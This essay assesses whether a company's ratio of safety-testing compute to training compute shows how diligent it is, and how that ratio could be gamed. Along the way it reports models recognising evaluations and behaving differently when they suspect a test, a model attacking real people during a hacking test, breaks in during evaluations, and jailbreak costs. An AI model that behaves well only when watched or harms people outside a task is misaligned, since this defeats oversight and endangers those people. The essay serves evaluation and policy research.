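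If a company replaced such a challenge with an automated search that found the same weaknesses, its ratio of testing to training compute might rise sharply even though it had learned nothing more. The ratio might then fall as the automated attacker became more efficient. In the data-theft exercises, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than GPT-5.5 while using fewer tokens, so a company that switched to the better attacker could find more problems while reporting less testing compute.

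Access can also replace compute. Anthropic let red-teamers from the US and UK governments see the scores its classifiers gave their attempts, so they could tell when they were getting close and improve their attacks. An outside attacker normally learns only whether an attempt worked. Anthropic also found that working with testers over a long period uncovered more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation would.

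### When a model recognises the test

Even a large and varied set of tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real use if the model can detect that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It sometimes shows in the model's written reasoning, but in other cases researchers can identify it only from the model's internal activity.

Leading models now often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a UK government test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

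*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a narrower measurement from Anthropic's own audits of the model. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a second model judged whether awareness of the test had influenced a real choice. It found such an influence in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The two figures come from different tests, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would.

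Suppose, though, that a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96% of 300,000 runs, leaving only 12,000 in which it doesn't. If it never failed, the rule of three would put an upper bound of about one in 4,000 on its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test, rather than one in 100,000. The testers would need 7.5 million runs to get back to the original bound. If the model recognised the test every time, no number of runs would be enough.

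In red-teaming, failures are more informative than clean results. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who were not involved in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes that nothing is real, since the model may be wrong.

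Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than a failure. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. The two organisations disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being evaluated. Repeating the same test would not settle this, because both explanations predict good behaviour.

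Testers could learn more by changing whether the model believes it is being tested. They might run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, or suppress the internal activity linked to evaluation awareness, and see whether the model behaves differently. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much Mythos 5.2's behaviour changes, even though the company measures how often evaluation awareness occurs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

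The problem is probably smaller for simple misuse classifiers, which score a piece of text the same way whether a tester or a criminal wrote it. For tests of a model's own behaviour, a few hundred realistic scenarios may be more useful than millions of runs of a scenario that the model recognises as a test. Building realistic scenarios takes mostly staff time, so it would barely raise the testing ratio.

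## What the ratio can and cannot say about diligence

Some of the best tests barely raise the testing ratio, but outsiders can still learn something about diligence from it if careful companies usually have a reason to report higher ratios than careless ones. Economists have a theory of when companies have such a reason.

### Spence's condition

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described a job market in which employers cannot tell which applicants are productive. In a simple numerical example, productive workers are worth 2 units of pay and the others 1. Each year of schooling takes half a unit of effort for a productive worker and a full unit for anyone else. Employers pay 2 to applicants who have had enough schooling and 1 to the rest.

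If "enough" is 1.5 years, a productive worker gives up 0.75 to gain 1, and goes to school. The others would give up 1.5 to gain 1, so they stay away. Any requirement between one and two years separates the two groups, even if the school teaches nothing useful. For AI developers, the same condition would be:

cost to a careful company < benefit of looking careful < cost to a careless company

The condition fails if the only cost is the price of compute, because chips cost the same whoever rents them. The careful company also has to benefit from its tests. It might, for instance, find a flaw that would have been expensive to fix after release, or learn that it needs stronger safeguards. A careless company would release the model anyway, so the results are worth little to it and could even harm it, since a record of a known danger might turn up in court.

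Suppose training a model costs $500 million and a reputation for care brings in $10 million of extra business. A careful company values its test results at $8 million and a careless one at $1 million, however large the tests are. If customers expect a testing ratio of 1%, the tests cost $5 million and both companies run them. At 3%, the tests cost $15 million. The careful company still runs them because it gains $18 million in business and useful results, but the careless one doesn't because it would gain only $11 million. At 4%, the tests cost $20 million and neither company runs them. The ratio therefore distinguishes the two companies only if customers expect it to be between 2.2% and 3.6%.

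Larger rewards make the signal wasteful. If looking careful were worth $100 million, perhaps because a government contract depended on it, the range would become 20.2% to 21.6%. The careful company would then have to spend more than $100 million on tests it values at $8 million.

Some companies can also raise their testing ratio at lower cost for reasons unrelated to diligence. In Dean and Larsen's made-up example, 7% of the company's compute sits idle, slightly more than the 6.4% assumed earlier for its final training run. The company could push its ratio above 100% by running tests on the idle chips, paying for little more than electricity. A careful rival with no spare chips would have to delay other work to match that ratio.

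All this assumes that the careless company really runs the tests. If it can relabel other jobs as safety tests, the signal costs it almost nothing. With $10 million at stake and a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be about $100 million to make faking unprofitable. Audited compute reports like those Lifland proposes would raise the chance of catching a fake. AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). But Gan points out that the White House accord that six AI and chip companies joined in September sets no amount of compute for safety research.

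### Pledges

Companies can also signal by making promises. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied costly signals in AI, mainly as a way for governments to avoid misreading each other. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes them as pledges or actions that will hurt policymakers politically, reputationally or financially if they back down.

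In Spence's model, the worker pays for schooling before applying for the job. With CSET's kind of pledge, the sender is penalized later, and only if it breaks its word. A company that publishes last year's testing ratio has already paid for the compute, while one that promises to keep the ratio above 0.2% for its next model risks embarrassment or a fine if it falls short.

A compute pledge has to be precise enough for outsiders to tell whether the company has kept it. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute was vague enough that the company could still say it was keeping its word, so it had little to lose by backing away.

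### The same tests, a smaller ratio

Even an honestly reported ratio can mislead, because it depends on the size of the training run as well as on the amount of testing. The 100-billion-token test programme described earlier comes to 0.17% of training compute for a model trained on 20 trillion tokens. If the company trains its next model, of the same size, on 200 trillion tokens and repeats the programme exactly, the ratio falls to 0.017%.

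The ratio falls less when the model grows too, because each test token then takes more compute. If the company gets the tenfold increase by making both the model and its training data about 3.2 times as large, repeating the programme gives a ratio of about 0.053%.

A company has good reason to test more as its training runs grow, because more capable models need longer tasks and larger token budgets. But the number of trials needed to rule out a rare failure depends on how many people will use the model and how much harm a failure could do, and neither is proportional to training compute. A small developer with a modest model and few users could easily report a higher ratio than a leading company while leaving more danger undiscovered.

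Investors face a similar problem with research intensity, a company's research spending divided by its sales, because it rises when sales collapse. A large audit fee is ambiguous in another way, since it may reflect a thorough auditor or a client with messy accounts.

Better methods can also lower the ratio. *N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a substitute for automated red-teaming that doesn't need the tested model to answer or a second model to grade the answer. The method runs a conversation through the tested model, stops just before it would reply, and records its activations, the numbers its layers calculate as they process the text.

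They do this for ordinary conversations and for jailbreaks. The activations from ordinary conversations define a normal region. At each turn of every conversation, the software measures the angle at which the activations move away from that region. It then compares the spread of angles in jailbreaks with the spread in ordinary conversations. In Lin and colleagues' example, the two spreads differ more in a version of a small model with safety training than in versions without it.

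Lin and colleagues report that, across more than 40 models and 20 red-teaming strategies, their scores ranked models similarly to full red-teaming. Their method used less than 1% of the tokens and running time that full red-teaming needed.

If red-teaming made up half of the 100-billion-token programme and the company switched to this method, its ratio would fall from 0.17% to about 0.08%, but the company might be more careful than before. Fifty quick checks during training, each using 1% of the compute of a full red-teaming exercise, would together use half as much compute as one full exercise at the end, and the company could catch a problem while it was still easy to fix.

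A ranking cannot replace every test, though. The safest of 40 models may still fail too often to be released, and engineers cannot learn from a low score which attack worked. A sensible company would probably use ranking, which takes less compute, for frequent checks and keep full red-teaming for the final model. Its ratio would then depend on how it divided the work between the two, which readers could not see from the total.

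### Very low ratios and trends

Despite these objections, a very low ratio can still reveal neglect, because the compute spent on testing limits how many tests a company can have run. It doesn't measure the quality of those tests.

Suppose a company reports a ratio of 0.0001% for a model trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the T/(3D) formula, its testers used about 60 million tokens, barely enough for one attempt at a hacking task with the 50-million-token limit that AISI used. If the company also says that it tested the model's hacking ability thoroughly, it should explain how.

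A low ratio may have a good explanation. A government institute might have run the tests on its own chips, or the new model might be a slightly weaker version of one the company had already tested at length. But these are specific claims that the company can support with evidence. Outsiders can learn much less from a high ratio, since a company can use any amount of compute on bad tests.

The ratio is more useful for finding companies that deserve questions than for ranking the rest. The threshold below which a regulator asks questions could be quite low. For example, if a company says its model fails fewer than once in 100,000 ordinary conversations, a regulator can calculate the smallest test that would support the claim and check whether the reported compute would be enough to run it.

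A trend in one company's ratio is easier to interpret than a comparison between companies. Companies may use different chips, count different jobs as testing, and divide their research differently between experiments and final runs. A single company can use the same method for each model, or recalculate its earlier figures if the method changes.

Readers still need to know how training has changed, because the ratio can fall even when testing grows. Suppose a company's ratio falls from 0.2% to 0.1% between two models while its training data triples from 20 trillion tokens to 60 trillion. The formula gives 120 billion test tokens for the older model and 180 billion for the newer one, an increase of 50%. The company could show this increase without revealing the size of either training run by publishing the percentage change in test tokens alongside the ratio.

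### Judgements based on other evidence

Some of the most important safety decisions depend very little on the compute spent on testing. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company.

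Anthropic could no longer use most of its autonomy tests to answer this, because the models had become too good at them. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

The survey asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so staff who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as those who put it at zero. The opening line also told staff that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might encourage staff to understate the model's abilities.

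Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR dropped this objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

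METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this. It based its conclusion on its own evaluations and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

A testing ratio would have been little help in judging this decision. Anthropic could have run its saturated tests ten times as often and learned almost nothing more, while the survey that mattered most used practically no compute. METR suggested surveying more people, offering an answer such as "<1% chance", and using more neutral wording, all of which would also take little compute.

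METR also made a broader objection, that Anthropic's argument considered only whether AI could fully automate research and left out whether AI might speed up progress dangerously while people still set the overall direction. Extra compute would not have fixed that omission.

### Dangers of testing

Testing can also cause harm. The Hugging Face break-in began during an evaluation, and the four incidents Anthropic found in its transcripts happened during hacking tests.

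Testers looking for dangerous abilities often create the conditions for an accident. They may give the model hacking tools, a large token budget and a goal it can reach only by breaking into something. Sometimes they also remove its tendency to refuse. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious escape, 100,000 runs have almost a 10% chance of at least one.

A careful company might therefore postpone some tests until it has a more secure place to run them, or stop after fewer attempts. Either choice would lower its testing ratio. A rule that rewarded high ratios would instead encourage companies to run more tests on whatever systems were available. Companies should still test their models, since an untested model could cause the same harm after release, but outsiders should ask how a company contained its tests as well as how many it ran.

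### Proposed minimum shares

If a company published its ratio, readers would have no established safe minimum to compare it with. The best-known proposals cover safety work more broadly and measure it against something other than one model's training compute.

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan recounts. They argued that companies were investing far more in making AI powerful than in making it safe, and that spending on the two should be comparable. Their argument is about priorities and does not identify particular experiments that would need a third of the money.

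The one-third figure makes no sense as a ratio of testing compute to training compute. If a company gave a third of its research compute to safety and used a tenth for the final training run, safety would use more than three times as much compute as that run. A budget also includes salaries, which matter more than compute in some kinds of safety research.

A more recent proposal ties the share to capability. In the LessWrong forum essay *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that companies commit 25% of compute to safety by the time their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with the share rising after that. The index combines results from many tests into one score. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and ptd cites an estimate that AI will outperform the top human experts at around 210.

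The 25% comes from nuclear power, where, according to ptd, safety often takes 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost, even at the low end. The 205 seems to come from comparing disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, at $700 billion. For what is arguably the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, ptd puts the damage at $3 billion to $6 billion. Astra was the strongest public model at the time. ptd assumes AI becomes twice as dangerous with every 5 points on the index. The 36 points from 169 to 205 are just over seven doublings, or a factor of about 150, which would bring the damage to between $440 billion and $880 billion.

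ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. The 5-point rule comes from an older relationship between the index and METR's time horizons, and a model that can work for twice as long does not necessarily do twice as much damage. The estimate also starts from a single attack. As for the nuclear comparison, much of a plant's safety spending pays for physical protection such as containment buildings and backup cooling. The nearest equivalents in AI are safeguards and secure computing environments, rather than tests.

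The strongest argument for the proposal is political. ptd considers 25% far too low for AI that is about to surpass human experts, but thinks companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent for stricter limits later.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests a 25% minimum, for safety research that companies carry out openly. One of its options would add a 70% minimum for serving outside customers, leaving only 5% of a company's compute for everything else, including research to make models more capable. The proposal is meant to slow AI development as well as support safety work, so a company could meet the 25% minimum without testing its next model any more thoroughly.

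### Gan's model

Gan has tried to calculate how much devoting a larger share of compute to safety would reduce risk. He models one AI company over 18 months, during which its AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. The company starts with 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

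At every moment there is some chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Part of this danger builds up with the time a company spends at each level of capability, and part comes from each step to a higher level. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger by a percentage. Half of that knowledge arrives without any compute set aside for safety, for example from studying models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so if s is the share, the rate of learning compared with the starting rate is:

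½ + ½√(s / 5%)

Tripling the share from 5% to about 15% therefore speeds up learning by only 36%.

Gan then adds up the danger over the whole period to get a total, H, and calculates the probability of catastrophe as 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets this probability at 75% if the safety share doesn't change, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The same example supposes that a regime requiring proof of safety would cut the probability to 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and chooses the effectiveness of safety research so that the pause produces that 40%.

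A regulator can move compute from customers to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months. If the regulator raises the safety share to a constant 14.8%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it instead starts with more than a third of all compute on safety and brings the share back to 5% by the halfway point in capability, the probability falls to 51%. Acting early works better because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come, and because customers lose less while the models are weaker and the company has fewer chips.

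If the starting probability is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14% instead of 51%. In the model, the plan cuts H, the accumulated danger, by about 49% in both cases, so the final probabilities differ only because the starting ones do. Gan takes the starting probability from someone else's judgement, so neither 51% nor 14% is a forecast.

The halving depends on assumptions too. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety compute reduces the risk of losing control of AI. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts, and that safety knowledge stays just as useful for stronger models. Gan lists further limits: the model includes only one company, represents rivals by a deadline, and takes the growth in compute as given.

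No safety share in the model stands out as enough. If customers give up 34.5% of their services instead of 11.5%, and capability research still keeps its full share, the best plan Gan found lowers the probability from 75% to 36%. If they give up 69.1%, the probability is 30%. How large the safety share should be depends on what people are willing to lose in exchange for lower risk.

Gan's results are more useful for showing which uncertainties matter. In one exercise, a regulator had to choose a constant safety share without knowing how well safety research worked. The choice came within 0.15 percentage points of the best available one, provided that safety research did not also make AI more capable. When it might also have that effect, the worst shortfall was 5.9 points. Knowing whether it did would have removed that shortfall, but knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not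 have reduced it. Companies therefore have a good reason to report dual-purpose work, which serves both safety and capability, separately.

None of these proposals sets a minimum for testing alone. Bengio and co-authors also include ethical use, while ptd and the AI Futures Project cover safety compute in general. Gan measures safety knowledge by how much it reduces danger, not by the number of tests.

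A regulator could set a minimum for testing compute by deciding which failures and abilities a company had to check for, choosing token budgets and numbers of attempts, and adding up the compute. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, the 100-billion-token capability programme and a separate set of 300,000 agent trials would together take about 0.7% as much compute as training. That percentage would change with every model, so it would be better to require the tests themselves.

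### Other things a company could publish

A plot of test scores against token budgets doesn't include training compute, so unlike the ratio, it stays meaningful when training grows tenfold. But a company needs a separate plot for each test and could leave out an entire kind of danger. A total for test compute is cruder but harder to limit to a few favourable examples.

Disclosing testers' time and access gives readers information that the compute ratio does not. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. It gives the dates of the assessment, February 16 to March 16, and states whether the companies removed information important to the conclusions. For its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR lists the non-public documents it received and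 says it had them from March 6 until it delivered its final versions on April 27. These details show that the reviewers had weeks to work and saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with staff.

These details take almost no effort to publish and reveal no trade secrets. But time and access are inputs, like compute, so a reviewer can have two months and full access and still miss the main problem.

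Safety test results from before and after a company adds safeguards come closer than the ratio to what outsiders want to know. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies need to publish both. Testing before safeguards are added measures how dangerous the model would be if someone removed or bypassed them, while testing afterwards measures how well they work. Companies and outside evaluators rarely ran both tests.

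*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a summary for the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the point with four models that are now old. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used harmless-looking chemistry questions to estimate each model's knowledge. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone making a chemical weapon might send, and counted how often each model complied.

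| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on the chemistry questions, but GPT-4o complied with far more of the dangerous requests, a difference that the chemistry questions alone would not have shown. If the models had been tested only on the dangerous requests, o1 would have looked much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 would be the more worrying model if its safeguards failed. OpenAI could have used the same amount of compute to test both of its models, so a testing ratio might not have distinguished them.

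A company can also report what it costs to break its safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compares four more recent models by this cost. Its testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. They broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, and Grok's weakest area for $24.

Outsiders can compare these prices directly with what a criminal might be able to spend, which they cannot do with a percentage of training compute. But a figure of $14,000 might mean either that the safeguards are strong or that the testers missed a cheaper attack. To judge which, readers would need to know how hard the testers had looked. Test compute would help show this, along with the number of testers, their experience and the methods they tried.

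## How the figure could be gamed

If regulators or customers start to reward a high testing ratio, companies will look for ways to raise it, including ways that don't improve testing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which *Safetywashing* quotes in its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." At present, a company that tests heavily probably does so because it wants the results. Once contracts or share prices depend on the ratio, a high figure may reflect only the company's wish to report one.

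### Drift and deception

A company can lie about the figure, for instance by recording part of a training run as a test. It can also drift towards a higher figure without lying, through a series of reasonable choices. For the imaginary model trained on 20 trillion tokens of text and 5 trillion of reinforcement learning, 100 billion tokens of tests come to 0.125% of training compute. The finance team leaves out reinforcement learning because it has always reported that separately, and the ratio rises to 0.17%. The testers replace a small grading model with one as large as the model under test, because it makes fewer mistakes, and the ratio rises to 0.33%. Publication then slips by six months, and the report's writers include the tests run since release, which used as much compute as the earlier ones. This raises the ratio to 0.67%, more than five times the original figure, although the testers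 gave the model no more tasks before release than they had planned to.

Dean and Larsen make a similar distinction for compute disclosures in general. They think executives might deceive the public and staff might conspire without leadership's knowledge, but they also list "Goodharting", which "can happen without explicit deception". Fines may deter liars but have little effect on people who believe they are following the rules. Tighter definitions help more with drift but do little to stop someone willing to falsify records.

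### Adding to the testing total

The examples below use the simpler model trained on 20 trillion tokens, whose 100 billion tokens of tests give a ratio of 0.17%.

The easiest tactic is to relabel capability work as safety testing. Suppose the company also runs 200 billion tokens of coding exercises to decide which version of the model to sell. If it files them under "cybersecurity evaluation", the ratio triples to 0.5%. A list of the largest jobs, with the team that asked for each one and the decision it informed, would expose this.

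A company could also describe a random sample of its projects. Dean and Larsen suggest including about 30 non-capabilities projects in each disclosure, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. In the earlier example, testing took 0.5 of the 4 units of non-capabilities research, so only about four of the 30 descriptions would cover tests. Drawing all 30 from the testing jobs would be a better check on the testing ratio. If a twentieth of the testing compute were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would still miss it about 21% of the time, but it would almost certainly reveal relabelling on the scale of the coding exercises.

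A company could also repeat tests whose results it already knows. Raising the number of attempts at each of 1,000 tasks from 100 to 1,000 lifts the ratio to 1.7%. The extra attempts could matter for a task that the model solves once in 500 tries, but they add no information about a task it solves every time. A plot of the score against the number of attempts would be flat, exposing the padding. The company should also publish the number of distinct tasks.

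Inefficient grading is harder to criticise, because a large grader is often justified. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a few lines of software can check whether the model found the hidden text. If five copies of the model under test read every transcript and vote instead, grading uses 500 billion tokens and the ratio rises to 1%. The same vote might be worthwhile for judging laboratory instructions, where mistakes are subtle. Readers could tell wasteful grading from useful grading if the company listed grading compute separately and reported how often each grader agreed with human experts.

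Companies that report chip-hours could also raise the ratio by running their tests inefficiently. Publishing the number of test tokens as well would reveal this.

Finally, a company can count tests run after release. If it runs another 500 billion tokens of tests in the nine months after launch, the ratio again reaches 1%. Those tests may be valuable, since people keep finding new attacks, but they come too late to affect the decision to release the model. Publishing separate totals for the periods before and after release would fix this. A third total, for tests finished before the company's own staff and agents began using the model, would also help, because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it.

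### Shrinking the training total

Legal compute thresholds also give companies a reason to keep their training count low. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four kinds of loophole in these thresholds: fine-tuning an existing model, using one model to train another, expanding a small model into a larger one, and relying more on inference. The same methods would raise the ratio of testing to training compute if a company counted only the last stage of training.

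A company could inflate the ratio by leaving out the compute used to train earlier models. Suppose it uses 60 units of compute to train a small model, adds parameters, trains the enlarged model for another 40 units, and spends 0.2 units on testing. Testing is 0.2% of all the training compute, but 0.5% of the last stage alone. Similarly, if a teacher model took 95 units to train and the released model took 5 units to learn from its answers, leaving out the teacher would raise the ratio from 0.2% to 4%. To expose either tactic, the company would have to publish a list of every base model and teacher, with the compute used to train each.

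A statement about training compute can leave unclear what the figure includes. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many used considerably less. A clarification on Twitter added that this includes reinforcement learning. Without the clarification, anyone who used the number as a denominator would have had to guess whether reinforcement learning was counted.

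The choice of week can change the ratio more than any of these. Imagine a ten-week project in which training takes 11 units of compute in each of the first nine weeks and 1 unit in the last. Testing takes 0.02 units a week until the final week, when it takes 0.82. Over the whole project, the ratio is 1%. In the final week it is 82%, and in every other week it is about 0.2%. A company could publish only the final week's ratio, and it would be accurate. Publishing totals for the whole project or choosing the reporting dates before it begins would prevent this.

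### Compute outside the company

Dean and Larsen list seven attacks on their proposed disclosures. Their diagram places five between the chips and the company's internal log, and two between the log and the published figures. Those two are doing capability work on external compute and misclassifying capability work, and Dean and Larsen single them out as possible without explicit deception.

Ordinary business decisions can move work to external compute. A company might buy training data that a supplier generated on its own chips, or its engineers might prefer a rival's coding agent. Lifland points out that a company could use other companies' models for its AI research, or have its own publicly available models do research and then bring the results in-house.

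Suppose training a model would take 100 units of compute, including 40 to generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning. If the company buys those attempts from a supplier, its own training compute falls to 60 units, and 0.2 units of safety testing rises from 0.2% of training compute to 0.33%. The company may have bought the data because it was cheaper, and it records the invoice openly in its accounts.

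Customers' conversations can have the same effect when the company trains on them. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, 2 units of compute serve customers and also contribute to training. Adding them to the 6.4 units assumed earlier for the final run would lower the testing ratio from 7.8% to 6%.

Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state in their reports that they do not buy data or research from outside. A manager who then moved research to a supplier would make the report false, rather than exploit an omission. A company that does buy data or research could instead publish how much it spent, so that readers could estimate the missing compute.

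Misclassification is harder to prevent with a statement, because people can sincerely disagree about what counts. Dean and Larsen admit that capability work is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases. They propose that AI and people sort the jobs together. If the people who write the sorting instructions also want a high testing ratio, they can decide each edge case in good faith and still decide most of them in the developer's favour. A published rule for doubtful cases, like Westover and Sheffield's preference for counting them as capability work, would leave less room for this.

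The compute disclosures are also meant to verify a slowdown, and an error that is acceptable for that purpose may be too large for the testing ratio. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is small compared with the 64% that capability research takes in their illustration, but it is 12 times the 0.5% assumed for safety testing. Auditors could therefore confirm a slowdown while remaining almost completely unsure of the company's testing ratio. Dean and Larsen also say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

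### Work with two purposes

Jobs that serve both safety and capability are the hardest to classify. Suppose 40 billion of the company's 100 billion test tokens go to hacking exercises that the security team needs for a release decision and the product team uses to compare models. The company could honestly report a ratio of 0.17% by counting them or 0.1% by leaving them out.

Listing the disputed jobs separately only partly helps, because the purpose of a job can change after the job finishes. The company might publish its ratio in May and decide in August to train its next model on the successful attempts. The log that Dean and Larsen propose would record whether the output of internal inference feeds into training, so the company could correct its earlier figure.

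No record of chips, tokens or datasets would show what people learned from the test results. A researcher who reads the transcripts might notice that the model gives up whenever a command fails, and then design training exercises to make it more persistent. The test would then have made the next model more capable, even though none of the test's output went into training.

A loose rule about what counts as safety testing lets companies include nearly all their evaluation. But if a strict rule stops counting a test as soon as it helps the product team, the safety team has a reason to withhold its findings, including those about flaws that the product team could fix.

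### Safetywashing

The confusion between safety and capability predates the proposals for compute disclosure. In 2024 Richard Ren and co-authors called presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety "safetywashing". *Safetywashing* compared scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with the models' general ability to find out how easily this could happen.

The researchers gave each model a capability score based on 12 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score was the single scale that best captured how the models differed across those benchmarks, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models. They then calculated how closely the ranking of models by capability matched the ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings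 are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on overseeing advanced AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions such as approving loans | 33.2% |
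| TAP | Resistance to automatically written jailbreaks | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the paper cites a correlation of 81.5% between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability, so a company could improve its results on them simply by training a larger model.

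The paper says safetywashing can happen "intentionally or not", and one of its examples seems more accidental than deceptive. A bias benchmark called BBQ includes ambiguous questions, which test whether a model falls back on stereotypes, and clearer versions for comparison. Scores on the clearer questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability. The benchmark's creators had explained what those questions were for, but developers including Google DeepMind still reported those scores as a measure of safety.

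A company could therefore use a lot of compute on benchmarks that mostly track capability, then report both a high testing ratio and rising safety scores. Publishing each benchmark's correlation with capability, as the paper recommends for new safety tests, would expose this. But a test of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP is still worth keeping even if that correlation is strongly negative.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Models' results on the usual score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with their results on a general-knowledge test. The correlation was only 0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe. R-Judge can therefore look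 like a test of capability or of something else, depending on which score is used.

A program could also get an F1 score of 0.69 by answering "unsafe" every time, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. That is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. A company that reported only its F1 score would therefore not show that its model could tell safe behaviour from unsafe, however many times it ran the benchmark.

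Wang and colleagues also found that correlations can change a lot as researchers add models. The correlation between specificity and general knowledge fell from 0.85 with their first nine models to 0.16 with 20. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the 2024 results, which came from 26 chat models that are now old.

Safety benchmarks often disagree, so a company can also exploit the choice of which results to report. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but had the lowest specificity on R-Judge. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models consistently, while safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often had correlations near or below zero with each other. According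 to the paper, this need not mean the benchmarks are badly designed, since a concept like bias may have many dimensions. But a company could run several refusal benchmarks, publish only the best result, and still report both the score and the compute truthfully. To rule this out, it would need to list every safety test it ran or commit to a list in advance.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. The incentive to choose flattering tests is strongest in these cases, because a company that picked only benchmarks on which more capable models do better would miss these problems.

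### Discouraging better tests

A published ratio could also make honest companies test less well. Suppose a safety team has $2 million to spend on a model that cost $500 million to train. If the team buys compute for testing, the ratio rises by about 0.4 percentage points. If it hires biologists to look for mistakes in the model's laboratory advice, the ratio hardly changes. The biologists might find more mistakes, but a manager with a target ratio to meet would have a reason to choose the compute.

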